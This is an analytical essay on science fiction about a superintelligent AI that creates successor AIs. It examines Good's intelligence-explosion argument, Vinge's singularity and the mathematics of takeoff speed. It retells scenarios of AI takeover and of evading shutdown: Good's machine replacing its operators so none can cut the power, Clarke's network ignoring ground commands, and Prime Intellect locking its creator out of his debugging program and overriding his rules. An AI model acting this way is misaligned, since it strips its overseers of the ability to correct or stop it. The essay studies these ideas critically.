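# Science fiction about a single superintelligent AI that creates other AIs

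## What this kind of story is, and the idea behind it

In much science fiction about artificial intelligence (AI), people build a single thinking machine that surpasses them and then makes or commands other machines without asking anyone. *The Matrix* (Wachowski and Wachowski, 1999) summarizes this plot in one line of dialogue. Morpheus, who leads a crew of human rebels, tells a newcomer that early in the twenty-first century humanity celebrated the birth of AI, "a singular consciousness that spawned an entire race of machines." He says the survivors know only part of the history and don't know which side struck first. He doesn't explain how the first mind made the others, how long it took, or whether and why they obeyed it.

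Three tests distinguish this plot from other robot fiction. First, one AI must be dominant. Second, it must make or direct other machines that think, so a factory of mindless drones doesn't count. Third, it must do this without human approval, although people may have built the first machine. An AI that passes all three is a *creating AI*. HAL 9000, the malign ship's computer in *2001*, fails the second test because it works alone. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, treats HAL as the most famous case of dangerous machine intelligence in fiction. The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) do most of the work in the factory that makes more robots, but no single robot rules the others, and humans hold the senior posts and the formula.

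Other cases are less clear-cut. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, many Minds of roughly equal standing run a civilisation together, so no single one dominates. The TechnoCore in Dan Simmons's Hyperion novels looks like one enemy to humans, but it is a society of AIs split into factions with rival aims. The operating systems in Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) outgrow their users and need nobody's permission, but there are many of them and none is in charge. Dominance is a matter of degree, and a story that starts with one dominant AI may not keep it, since an AI it creates may become its rival.

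The AIs that the creating AI makes also vary. A *successor* is a more capable AI that takes over its designer's work. A *subordinate AI* carries out part of the creating AI's plan. A *copy* is the same mind running somewhere else, which adds numbers, or a spare in case of attack, but no new ability. Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) begins with copying. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, the novel's program learns to break into computers and spread itself through them, and only later works out how to raise its own intelligence.

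These differences matter to the plot because each kind of created AI gives its creator a different problem. An AI that designs a successor is in roughly the position its human makers were once in, relying on a mind it can't outthink. An AI that makes subordinates faces the older problem of how much judgement to allow a servant. A copy starts with its original's goals but may not keep them after different experiences. Gradual change in goals as an AI is copied, modified or succeeded is called *value drift*.

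### Good's argument

The plot has an argument behind it, and the usual source for that argument is the British mathematician Irving John Good. Most of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is about how a brain stores meaning and recalls it, because Good thought that designers would need to understand human thought better before they could build such a machine. The part that people remember takes up only a few sentences. Spelled out, with one step that Good leaves to the reader, it runs like this:

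1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine is a better designer of machines than any human.
4. Humans managed to design the ultraintelligent machine. A better designer should be able to improve on it.
5. The improved machine is a better designer still, so the reasoning applies again.

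Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". People now use separate terms for parts of his idea. *Superintelligence* is roughly his ultraintelligent machine, a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. *Recursive self-improvement* is the loop in steps 4 and 5, in which an AI improves AI design and the improved AI does so again. An *intelligence explosion* occurs when that loop accelerates until AI far exceeds human ability.

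Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. That seems too strong, because the argument needs several premises that the famous sentences leave out.

The argument depends first on someone being able to build the first machine. Good thought this would more likely than not happen within the twentieth century, and it didn't. The delay doesn't affect the rest of the argument, which is about what would follow if the machine were built.

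Step 4 is weaker than it looks. Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, but large organisations design computers, drawing on the work of everyone who came before them. A machine could outperform every individual engineer and still be less capable than the whole profession that produced it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use a more useful standard, describing an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that ends in systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole". Good's definition also assumes that the machine is skilled at every task. A real system might be superb at mathematics but mediocre at designing its own replacement, and then the loop would not start.

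Repeated improvement can still have a ceiling. Suppose that the first redesign adds 10 units of ability, and that each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never passes 20. In general, if the first gain is *g* and each later gain is *r* times the one before, the total approaches a ceiling of *g*/(1 − *r*) when *r* is less than 1, and grows without limit when *r* is 1 or more. Good's five steps don't determine *r*. Better designers produce better designs, but the next improvement may also be harder to find than the last, and the argument doesn't establish which effect is stronger.

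Another assumption behind the argument is that thinking is the scarce resource. Someone or something still has to make the parts, supply the power and run the experiments that show whether a design works, and greater intelligence shortens those jobs without eliminating them. This is probably one reason successors and subordinate machines so often appear in the same story, since an AI that wants to build a successor without human help needs machines to do the physical work.

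Finally, something has to set the machine to work on the task. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM six years before the paper, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine". There, people assign the work, but in the stories the machine starts by itself, which requires a further assumption about its goals. A machine with its own goals might even refuse, because a cleverer successor with different goals would be a threat to it.

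Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He expected it to be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes this condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and replies that such a machine would no more be people's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

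By 1970 Good had become warier. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Good rejects the idea that people could simply switch the machine off. The machine could recommend its own operators, ask for them to be well paid, and later replace them with robots so that nobody was left to cut the power. This is more or less the plot of these stories, including the lack of human approval for the machine's steps.

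### Who had the idea first

Fiction writers described what might happen when machines boost their own intelligence about thirty years before Good did, and part of the idea is a century older than his paper. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* nevertheless credits Good with being the first to point it out.

On 13 June 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who had recently read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. He treats machinery as a new kingdom of life that develops far faster than plants or animals, and concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Humans would become to machines what the horse and the dog are to humans, and would probably be well looked after, since the machines would still need people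 to feed them, repair them and help with "the parturition of their young". Butler first says that humans will always do this last job, but a few lines later he allows that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs, and observes that machinery already helps to make machinery. He closes by calling for the destruction of every machine. It's hard to know how seriously to take the letter. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a historical account of machines that reproduce and evolve, commentators still disagree on whether Butler meant to support Darwin's theory or to criticise it.

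Butler returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where three chapters present a treatise from an imaginary country. In the first, *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise's writer says that he doesn't fear any existing machines but is alarmed by "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different". He also responds to the objection that machines don't breed. He argues that other machines helped to produce almost every machine, and that a complicated machine is more like a city than a single animal, so one device doesn't need to make a complete copy of itself. Still, Butler grants the machines only "the germ of a true reproductive system".

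Butler wrote about succession and speed, but not about an AI that creates other AIs. His machines are a population with no leader. Humans do all the designing, and the machines improve because people keep paying for better ones.

Between the wars, American magazines filled that gap. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a companion chapter to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, picks out S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata" (*Weird Tales*, 1929). Wright's machines reproduce without help and design their own offspring, and humanity dies out. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932) came closer still to Good's version, with a super-intelligent machine whose creation leads to further rounds of better machines. In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), weapons learn to design new kinds of weapon. All three appeared before Good's 1959 lecture.

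The stories mostly lack a convincing reason why machines would take over. Wright presents the takeover as the next stage of evolution, much as Butler had, so a reader who doubts that evolution works that way has no cause to worry. Good's version relies only on the observation that designing a machine is a kind of thinking, not on natural selection, and this is why his few sentences spread more widely than the fiction did.

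Good also had predecessors among mathematicians. In lectures from 1948 and 1949 that Muehlhauser quotes, John von Neumann argued that an automaton below a certain level of complexity can build only things simpler than itself. Above that level it can build its equal or its better, and the process "can become explosive". He was writing about complexity rather than intelligence, but the threshold reappears in later accounts. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), restates Good's idea as a snowball that starts rolling once AI passes some level. Alan Turing argued more directly in 1951 that machines that could learn would soon outstrip our "feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them to take control.

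Vinge gave the idea its lasting name. The *technological singularity* is the point after which superhuman minds make the future unpredictable to humans. He used the word "singularity" in a short piece in *Omni* magazine in 1983 and developed the idea ten years later in the essay quoted above, which he wrote for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. Vinge notes that von Neumann, as a colleague recalled, had already spoken of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. But Vinge thinks von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, while Vinge himself considers superhuman minds essential to the singularity. He argues that once minds greater than ours drive progress, that progress will include creating still greater minds, at shorter and shorter intervals.

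He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also listed four ways it might come: computers that wake up, whole networks that wake up, people so closely joined to computers that they count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Only the first clearly fits the story of a single machine. He expected the runaway to happen, but he also described a version of the problem of returns. If people couldn't automate the ever more complex work of designing hardware, hardware progress would level off and the runaway would never begin.

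Vinge thought science fiction writers were the first to feel the effect. They extrapolate for a living, and more and more of them were running into "an opaque wall across the future". An author can't easily write the thoughts of a mind that is assumed to be beyond any author's. Forecasting the singularity is difficult for the same reason. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, a paper that applies Karl Popper's criticism of historical prophecy to the subject, places talk of the singularity somewhere between technological prediction and prophecy. This seems a fair description of Vinge's forecast, since he gave a range of dates for an event after which, he said, our models stop working.

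### Alignment, singletons and takeoff

Good's argument is about the machine's ability. It doesn't establish what the machine will pursue, whether it will have rivals, or how long its ability will take to grow, so a writer has to decide these things.

*Alignment* is the match between what an AI pursues and what its makers want it to pursue. Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* calls Hollywood's spontaneously evil machine "just silly" and argues that the real danger is a machine that becomes extremely good at achieving the wrong thing. In a story where an AI creates other AIs, this problem returns with every generation, because a machine that serves its makers faithfully may still build a successor that doesn't.

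The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *singleton* for a single decision-making power at the top of the world that no rival can check. Muehlhauser finds the idea before the term existed, in a 1966 text by Cade. Cade reasoned that any nation with a superhuman machine would have to give it full information and, in effect, full control, or else lose out to a nation that did. The race would end in "a single supreme central authority". The weak point is the assumption that one competitor gets far ahead of all the others, which depends a great deal on speed.

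*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days or months, and a slow one lasts many years. These labels are imprecise. *What is superintelligence?* (2016), an explainer for general readers, uses "moderate" for a scenario in which AIs are still less intelligent than a smart adult late in 2065 but far more intelligent than Einstein in 2066.

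## How fast the machine outgrows its makers

The speed of a takeoff in fiction depends a good deal on its trigger, and writers have mostly used four. People connect many machines into one, a network wakes up without anyone intending it, a computer's owners keep adding parts until it passes a threshold, or a machine rebuilds itself. Only the last involves recursive self-improvement. In the other three, people do all the engineering beforehand, and a superior mind then appears in a single step.

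### Machines that wake up

In Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), a story of about a page, engineers link the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one machine that combines all the knowledge of all the galaxies. Dwar Ev throws the switch, and Dwar Reyn asks the machine whether there is a God, a question that no single machine has been able to answer. "Yes, now there is a God," it replies. Ev leaps for the switch, but lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

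In Brown's story, the machine outgrows its makers in the time it takes to ask it one question. Brown doesn't explain why pooling knowledge should produce a better mind, or how a calculator came to control the weather. Machines that each fail at a problem may well fail at it together, and a larger store of knowledge is not in itself a better mind. The joke depends on skipping every intermediate stage, so it would be odd to complain too much about these gaps, but the story contains almost no account of how a machine could outgrow its makers.

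In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), the machine escapes its makers' control in about a day. Satellites have joined the world's telephone systems into one network, in which the switches act as neurons. One day in 1975 every telephone rings at once, and a group of engineers works out that they have heard the cry of something newly born. The network begins to use military systems. By the time the engineers decide to shut down the satellites, the satellites have stopped obeying commands from the ground. The story follows the second of the four routes on Vernor Vinge's later list, in which a network wakes up.

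Clarke's premise is that enough switches make a mind. But the number of switches can't be sufficient, because the way they connect matters too. Engineers arrange telephone switches to route calls, and it isn't clear why a bigger network of them would do anything except route more calls. The premise does explain why the humans respond late, since they weren't trying to build a mind and so weren't watching for one.

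In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), the same process takes years. The authorities who run a penal colony on the Moon install a computer to control the catapult that launches grain shipments to Earth. Because it has spare capacity, they give it other jobs, adding memory and processing units with each one. By its third year it has about one and a half times as many artificial neurons as a human brain has real ones, and it becomes conscious. Its technician names it Mike. Mike helps the prisoners win their independence, but near the end an explosion destroys his personality and leaves a powerful but ordinary computer.

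Mike's awakening is the best argued of these, because Heinlein gives a history of who added what and why. But Mike doesn't design any of the additions, and his growth depends on people having work for him. If they had stopped finding new jobs for him in the second year, he would presumably never have woken up. A threshold of this kind explains how a machine could match a person, but not how it would then far surpass people, which needs some process that continues after the awakening.

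### The machine that rebuilds itself

Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* describes such a process in enough detail to show what it depends on. Williams, a programmer, outlined the novel in 1982, wrote it in 1994 and put it online in 2002.

A computer scientist called Lawrence spends about ten years developing a series of conversational machines and builds Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics into them. The machine may not harm a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey humans unless an order would break the First Law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two laws. Lawrence keeps his source code secret so that no army can remove the laws.

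A chip company, ChipTec, offers Lawrence processors that signal to one another instantly and without wires, through a fictional quantum phenomenon called the Correlation Effect. The new chips help him more than the company realises, because his processors spend most of their time waiting for a free channel to other processors, and faster communication removes this main limit on the design. It takes eleven months and four days to fill a warehouse with ten million of the new chips and switch on the result, Prime Intellect.

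About a month later, Lawrence has refused to adapt Prime Intellect for military use, and ChipTec plans to close the project within two months. Prime Intellect recognises that Lawrence's job and its own existence are at stake, and that a commercially useful discovery might save both. It asks for the company's classified test data on the Correlation Effect. In less than a minute it works out a new theory of physics, which implies that its own chips, used in a different pattern, can move matter. It tries this on Lawrence's briefcase, which vanishes, reappears in the air above the table and falls because Prime Intellect forgot to hold it up.

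Lawrence tries to limit the new power through his debugging program. Prime Intellect accepts a rule against altering people without their permission and another against reading their minds. It rejects a third, against using technology to change a person's surroundings without permission, because that rule conflicts with something it is already doing under the First Law. It has found a hospital less than two kilometres away, where the heart of a 106-year-old cancer patient, Caroline Hubert, has just stopped after a nurse gave her too much morphine. Lawrence guesses what is happening. He could still go down to the basement and cut the machine's electricity, but he can't bring himself to do it.

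Prime Intellect restarts Caroline's heart, removes the morphine molecule by molecule and then removes the tumours. It then runs out of capacity, since it can't keep her alive and study how human bodies work at the same time. One of its programs, which searches at random for useful associations, connects Prime Intellect's ability to control matter with the fact that it is made of matter. Prime Intellect takes some rejected silicon crystals from the back of the warehouse and repeatedly copies the working part of its own design into one of them. The copying takes nearly fifteen minutes, and the checks take another five. The finished block is a metre long and nearly ten times as powerful as the machine that fills the building.

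Prime Intellect uses the new capacity to read a medical encyclopaedia and learns that Caroline is simply old, and that everyone else will grow old too. Lawrence watches mirrored boxes of new hardware multiply in the park outside. When a general orders a nuclear strike on the site, Prime Intellect tells him that it has already replaced every radioactive atom on Earth with a harmless one. The characters later call these events the Night of Miracles.

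Good left open why a machine would start improving itself, and this part of the novel gives a reason. Lawrence never asks Prime Intellect to do so. Its motive comes from the words "through inaction" in the First Law. It improves itself to save one woman, but the improvement lets it see billions of other people who need saving, so it has a duty to improve again. Each gain in ability enlarges the task, so the machine is never good enough. This loop seems easier to imagine in the real world than anything else in the book.

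The growth is less convincing as redesign. Williams calls the first crystal an extension, not a second Prime Intellect. It uses the same electronics as before, and Lawrence would have built the same thing if ChipTec had given him another hundred million processors. The main change is in the speed of manufacture. People took eleven months to assemble the original, while the machine makes something nearly ten times as powerful in twenty minutes, about 24,000 times faster. Almost all of that speedup comes from its control over matter, which also supplies the power and carries off the heat. Williams thus removes the problem of making, testing and running parts by adding a law of physics.

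### The life it imposes, and how it ends

The Change, a larger event, follows the Night of Miracles. In it, Prime Intellect rewrites itself and takes over running the universe. It stops simulating nature in full and stores only the properties of things that matter to people. By the last part of the novel, this arrangement has lasted about 590 years. Nobody dies or falls ill. People can have any object or surroundings they ask for, and can turn themselves into animals or give up their bodies altogether.

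Caroline, now young again, hates it. She has become a "Death Jockey", one of a group who have themselves killed in elaborate ways for sport, knowing that Prime Intellect must bring them back each time. Then she learns that about four hundred other worlds held life at the time of the Change. Prime Intellect has stored all of it in an inactive state, because aliens might one day threaten humans and don't count as "human" under Lawrence's definition. She crosses an artificial ocean to confront Lawrence and discovers that he has no control over the machine. It locked him out of his own debugging program during the Night of Miracles, and since then he has been able to look but not change anything.

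Looking turns out to be enough. For each possible action and each law, Prime Intellect calculates a ratio:

*action potential* = (impact under the law of acting) / (impact under the law of not acting)

Prime Intellect has to act when the ratio falls below 1. The ratio for reversing the Change was once 37. It fell to about 12 when Caroline drove a woman into permanent, self-inflicted bliss, and it is 4.6 when Caroline first sees it. The weak point is the definition of "human". Some people have learned to have Prime Intellect stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains, and they never do anything else. Prime Intellect counts them as human but doubts that they are.

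Caroline appeals to those doubts. She says she has not considered herself human since the Change, because a human needs something to work for, and the ratio drops to 3.8. She adds that people who fall into permanent pleasure never come out, and that given endless time everyone will fall in, so the Change will destroy more human lives than it saved. The ratio falls to about 1.12. When Lawrence says he agrees, it reaches 1.002. He then asks Prime Intellect to begin stimulating his pleasure centres, which makes him another example of what Caroline described, and the display shows 0.999.

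Prime Intellect now has to reverse the Change but lacks the resources to do it. It runs as billions of copies in a hierarchy, where a failed copy can recover only with the help of one above it. The contradiction makes the top copy fail, and because no copy above it can restart it, the failure spreads downwards. Caroline and Lawrence wake up young and naked on an Earth with no other people and no trace of human building. They have children, try to start again, and eventually die.

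Williams's essay *Prime Intellect and the Singularity* suggests that the escape may not be real. The pair might yet wake up inside the machine's world, in which case the empty Earth was Prime Intellect's improved way of keeping them happy. Williams also blames Lawrence for the outcome. The Three Laws don't separate short-term tasks from the goals that give a mind its reason for existing, and he thinks a system built around people's immediate wishes might be adequate for a demonstration but not for something with godlike power.

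### The arithmetic of acceleration

Williams times only one round of self-improvement. To see how a series of them could lead to a sudden takeoff, it helps to write the times down. Suppose that the first redesign takes a time *T*, and that each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time before it. The total is

*S* = *T* + *rT* + *r*²*T* + *r*³*T* + …

Multiplying both sides by *r* gives the same series without its first term, so *S* − *rS* = *T*, and therefore

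*S* = *T*/(1 − *r*), provided that *r* is less than 1.

The same sum gave a ceiling on ability in the discussion of Good's argument, but here *r* is a ratio of times instead of gains. The best-known example comes from an early essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, which *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes. In it, computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and once AIs do the work, those two years are measured in the AIs' subjective time. The first doubling takes 24 months. The AIs then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 12 months, then 6, then 3. With *T* at 24 months and *r* at one half, infinitely many doublings fit into 48 months.

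Most of those four years would look uneventful from outside. The first two doublings take 36 of the 48 months. The tenth takes less than a day and a half, and the twentieth about two minutes, by which time the machines run roughly a million times faster than at the start.

The total time is very sensitive to *r*. If each redesign takes nine tenths as long as the one before (*r* = 0.9), the whole series takes 20 years. If *r* is 0.99, it takes 200 years. If *r* is 1, every redesign takes 24 months, so an endless series would never finish. The same is true above 1, where each redesign takes longer than the last.

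Much depends on what would keep *r* low. In Yudkowsky's example, *r* is one half because each redesign takes the same amount of work while the workers double in speed. If each redesign makes the workers *s* times faster and the next redesign takes *d* times as much work, then *r* = *d*/*s*. When speed doubles each time, *r* stays below 1 only if the work less than doubles. If the work also doubles, the AIs progress at exactly the old human pace, however fast they think.

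The other parts of the job have to speed up along with the thinking. If the first redesign takes 23 months of thought and one month in a factory, and only the thinking time halves each round, the gaps between redesigns shrink towards one month but never go below it. A hundred redesigns take about twelve years, which is quick, but an infinite number can't fit into any finite time. Prime Intellect escapes this constraint by making its own parts from almost nothing.

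Even if every redesign is quicker than the last, so that *r* is always below 1, the total time can grow without limit. If the redesigns take 24 months, then 12, 8, 6, 4.8 and so on, with the *n*th taking 24/*n* months, *r* rises towards 1. The first thousand redesigns take about 15 years and the first million about 29. The total is guaranteed to be finite if *r* stays below some fixed number that is itself less than 1.

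Even if infinitely many redesigns fit into a finite time, the total gain in ability may be finite. Suppose the gains in the 48-month series also halve each time, as in the earlier example with a ceiling of 20 units. After 48 months the machine has gone through infinitely many versions but gained only 20 units. If the later gains are as large as the first, its ability grows without limit before the 48 months are up. The speed of the redesigns and the size of the gains are separate assumptions, so readers of a story that gives only the speed can't tell how capable the machine becomes.

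Hutter, a computer scientist, similarly distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*, a rapid increase in computing resources. A mind running a million times faster does a thousand years of thinking in a little under nine hours, but it may still be the same mind with the same blind spots. Hutter also asks whether anyone inside a world that speeds up uniformly would notice an explosion.

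He finds the argument from ever faster researchers the most compelling for a singularity, although he expects the laws of physics to rule out an infinite result. He replies to the physical objection that present computers are so far from those limits that the world would change beyond recognition long before reaching them. That seems right, so the infinite sum matters less than how many of its early terms occur. He also reports a more modest possibility from the economist Robin Hanson. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, about every 900 years after it, and about every 15 years since industrialisation. A similar jump could bring the doubling time down to a month or even a week. In that case *r* would be very small once and then return to 1, so growth would be extremely fast but would never become infinite on a particular date.

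### How long the stories take

Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956) follows a line of computers that design their own successors. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), an American defence computer links up with its Soviet counterpart. In the film *Terminator 2* (1991), the defence network Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware on 29 August. The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a short tale about Prometheus, a self-improving program.

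| Work | How the machine gains its power | Time from activation to dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Brown, "Answer" | Waking: people connect existing computers | Seconds |
| Clarke, "Dial F for Frankenstein" | Waking: a telephone network becomes a mind | About a day |
| Jones, *Colossus* | Waking: it exceeds its design, then links with a rival | A matter of days |
| *Terminator 2* | Waking: it learns until it becomes self-aware | 25 days |
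| Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* | Waking: people add parts | Up to three years to wake; Mike never takes over |
| Williams, *Prime Intellect* | Redesign: it extends its own hardware | About a month of ordinary running, then hours |
| Tegmark, the Prometheus tale | Redesign: it rewrites its own software | Under a day to outclass its makers, far longer to rule |
| Asimov, "The Last Question" | Redesign: each computer designs the next | Over ten trillion years to reach godlike power |

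In stories where the machine wakes up, it usually outgrows its makers quickly, and it doesn't need to improve itself to do so. In stories of redesign, the process takes anywhere from hours to trillions of years. *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast in the form of a story, puts it at months. In "The Last Question", the generations get further apart, which corresponds to a value of *r* above 1. So a quick takeover in a story isn't evidence that the machine improved itself, and recursive self-improvement doesn't guarantee a quick takeover.

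Counting from activation also makes the machine's growth look faster than it was. Prime Intellect's month leaves out Lawrence's ten years of work and the dozens of earlier models whose memories it inherited. Prometheus shows that a machine can surpass people long before it rules them if it has to earn money and win allies first.

The figures depend heavily on what the plot needs. In *Technical Background*, his notes on the novel, Williams says that in his 1982 outline the journey from faster-than-light signalling to control of the universe took a couple of thousand years. When he wrote the book in 1994 he "compressed things a bit", to roughly three years. The shorter timeline let Lawrence build the machine, fail to switch it off and live with what it did, whereas two thousand years would have needed a different cast for every stage. Williams had no new argument about machine intelligence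 for the change, and he says he doesn't find the book's account of AI development very realistic. He also expects that a real singularity would probably level off well short of Prime Intellect, because no mind can exploit a physical effect that doesn't exist.

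## Machines that design their own successors

A machine that designs a successor has to hand its work over to it, unlike Prime Intellect, which enlarges itself. The successor may be better than the older machine at everything, including getting what it wants. In fiction, these handovers take anywhere from a few minutes to millions of years, but writers have seldom explained why the older machine accepts them.

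### Three designs in about two days

Campbell sets "The Last Evolution" in 2538, when machines have long thought for themselves and only two million people remain, most of whom play games. Invaders from another star, the Outsiders, arrive with a green beam that kills all life but leaves machines unharmed. Roal, one of the last human scientists, tells the machines that they are the Outsiders' deadliest enemy because they can change themselves overnight. Moments later, a machine shows him a copy of the Outsiders' force-screen that it has already built into its own body.

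Nearly all the science machines then work together on a new brain, F-1. They feed it everything they have recorded, which fills about a tenth of its memory, and it becomes conscious within a day. It first asks Roal what he is thinking. He has been wondering why the electron in a hydrogen atom never falls all the way into the proton, which would destroy both and release the kind of energy the invaders use. His idea about this is a hunch, and it is the main human contribution to the new line of machines. F-1 can't see how logic would lead anyone to the idea, but when it works backwards from it, everything fits.

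F-1 immediately builds F-2, a metal torpedo about half Roal's size, and burns out its own generators doing so. F-2 says that F-1 could be repaired but adds, "It is not worth it, my type is better", and takes F-1 apart atom by atom. F-2 has all of F-1's memories, along with those of every other machine present, but sees no reason to keep F-1 going.

F-2 next makes a ruler machine, which directs the building of thousands of small warships, but they fail to stop the invasion. The green beams sweep the Earth from pole to pole and kill everything except Roal and his colleague Trest, whom F-2 protects with a shield. Under the shield, Roal suggests that the final stage of evolution will be a machine of pure force, and F-2 goes outside to make one.

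F-2 builds a power plant nearly 500 feet high and uses it to form a glowing ball about a foot across. F-2 tries to read the ball's mind and can't. The ball replies that things made of matter are inefficient and that it can exist alone, and then it fires. F-2 has already moved out of the way, and a stronger beam from the power plant destroys the ball. F-2 then makes a second ball, which tells F-2 that it once nearly destroyed everything, doubles in size within moments, and goes off to send the invaders home without killing them.

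Campbell notices that a successor might turn on its designer. F-2 couldn't inspect the ball, so its safety depended on controlling a power plant stronger than the ball. That worked only because the first ball attacked at once. A more patient enemy could have behaved as the second ball did, doubled in size, and attacked when the power plant could no longer stop it. Campbell doesn't explain what F-2 changed between the two attempts.

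It's also unclear whether F-2 needed to take the risk. By then it had told Roal that the Outsiders had no weapon deadly to machines, and that the machines would drive the Outsiders out because machines think and change faster. The two people it could still save were under its shield. It seems to have built the ball mainly because Roal had imagined one.

After that the chain stops. F-2 writes its account about 125,000 years later, when there are countless millions of beings of force, and mentions no better kind. Campbell's intelligence explosion therefore consists of three designs that took roughly two days' work, followed by a very long period without further advances.

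### An order to improve

Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), which he published as Don A. Stuart, begins long after the redesigning has ended. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a human-like race on the planet Dwranl builds a thinking machine and gives it the task of making better versions of itself. The result is a machine that takes care of all the race's basic needs.

mporcius (2021), a blogger who retells the story from the original magazine, describes what happens next. The Machine's instructions are to improve people's lives, so it takes over the work and the government. Over many generations the people become ignorant and start to worship it. It decides that solving all their problems isn't really improving their lives, and leaves. In the 1950s it reaches Earth, where it does the same things with the same result. In the early twenty-second century it shuts down the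 food dispensers and the air cars, makes what it takes to be an encouraging speech, and leaves again. It points out that some hobbyists know how to grow food. Most people don't, and many of them turn to cannibalism.

The Machine apparently kept its purpose through every redesign, but that didn't make its behaviour predictable. "Improve people's lives" at first meant feeding them and later meant abandoning them, because the Machine had changed its mind about what improves a life. Its makers couldn't have foreseen this by checking that the instruction was still there. The Machine's judgement isn't obviously good, either, since it had watched one species decline under its care and then gave a second species the same treatment.

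Campbell came closer to the problem of successors in a sequel, "Rebellion", although the designer in it is human. Aliens have ruled Earth for three thousand years and have bred people to be honest and obedient. As mporcius tells it, a man called Bar-73-R32 runs the breeding programme and wants to produce more original thinkers to help the economy. He knows that the aliens destroyed an earlier strain that showed signs of independence, so he breeds the new people in secret and becomes the first human in three thousand years to lie to the aliens. Although he doesn't object to alien rule, his successors do, and within a few generations they have driven the aliens into exile on Venus.

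This value drift has a clear cause. Bar-73-R32 selected for initiative, and people with initiative form their own views about who should be in charge. Any designer, human or machine, may find it hard to get initiative without those views.

### Ten trillion years of successors

Asimov's *The Last Question* follows a line of computers from 2061 to the end of the universe. Two drunken attendants of a giant computer, Multivac, bet five dollars on whether anyone could ever reverse entropy, the loss of the universe's usable energy. They ask Multivac, which replies that it has insufficient data for a meaningful answer. People put the same question to its successors and get the same reply.

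| Machine | When | What it looks like | What people have to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multivac | 2061 | Miles of machinery, much of it underground | Attendants enter data and translate the answers |
| Microvac | At least a thousand years later | A metal rod as long as the spaceship it steers | A family owns one and barely knows what it is |
| Galactic AC | About 20,000 years after Multivac | A web of force-beams a thousand feet across | People consult it through two-inch cubes |
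| Universal AC | No date given | A two-foot globe, with the rest in hyperspace | They no longer have any part in making it |
| Cosmic AC | At least 100 billion years on | Nothing in ordinary space | They can't comprehend its size or nature |
| AC | After ten trillion years | Nothing in ordinary space | The last human mind merges with it |

Multivac already adjusts and corrects itself, because no human could do this quickly or well enough. But Asimov doesn't say who designs the Microvac or the Galactic AC, and people may well have helped. The Universal AC is the first machine he describes as designing its own successor. Each Universal AC lasts a million years or more, gathers the data it needs to build a more capable machine, and then designs and builds it. Its data and individuality are "submerged" in the successor.

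By the end, all human minds have merged with AC, matter and energy are gone, and AC still exists only because it hasn't answered the question. It has collected all the data there will ever be, so it spends a timeless interval working out how the data fit together, and learns how to reverse entropy. Nobody is left to tell, so it answers by demonstration and says "LET THERE BE LIGHT!"

The Universal ACs are a very slow case of recursive self-improvement. Each takes over 300 million times as long to produce a successor as Campbell's machines take to produce F-1. The Cosmic AC says it has been collecting data on the question for a hundred billion years. If it means only itself and not its predecessors, a generation now lasts a hundred thousand times as long as before.

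Campbell's machines design their successors faster than Asimov's because they start with the results of centuries of research and face an approaching invasion fleet. Asimov's machines have no deadline and need data that they can't get by thinking harder. So a plot about machines designing their successors doesn't imply a fast or hostile takeoff. When humanity's original sun explodes in Asimov's story, the ACs have already built a new world for the people whose bodies are there.

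Asimov's chain stays friendly because its purpose never changes, a demanding assumption given that he doesn't explain how the machines preserve it. Suppose each handover preserves the purpose with probability *q*, and a lost purpose never comes back. The chance that the purpose survives *n* handovers is then *q*ⁿ. With million-year generations, there are 10,000 handovers in ten billion years. If one handover in 10,000 fails on average, the purpose has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long. Over 100 billion years, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. Keeping it at 90 per cent over that longer period would require a failure rate of no more than about one handover in a million.

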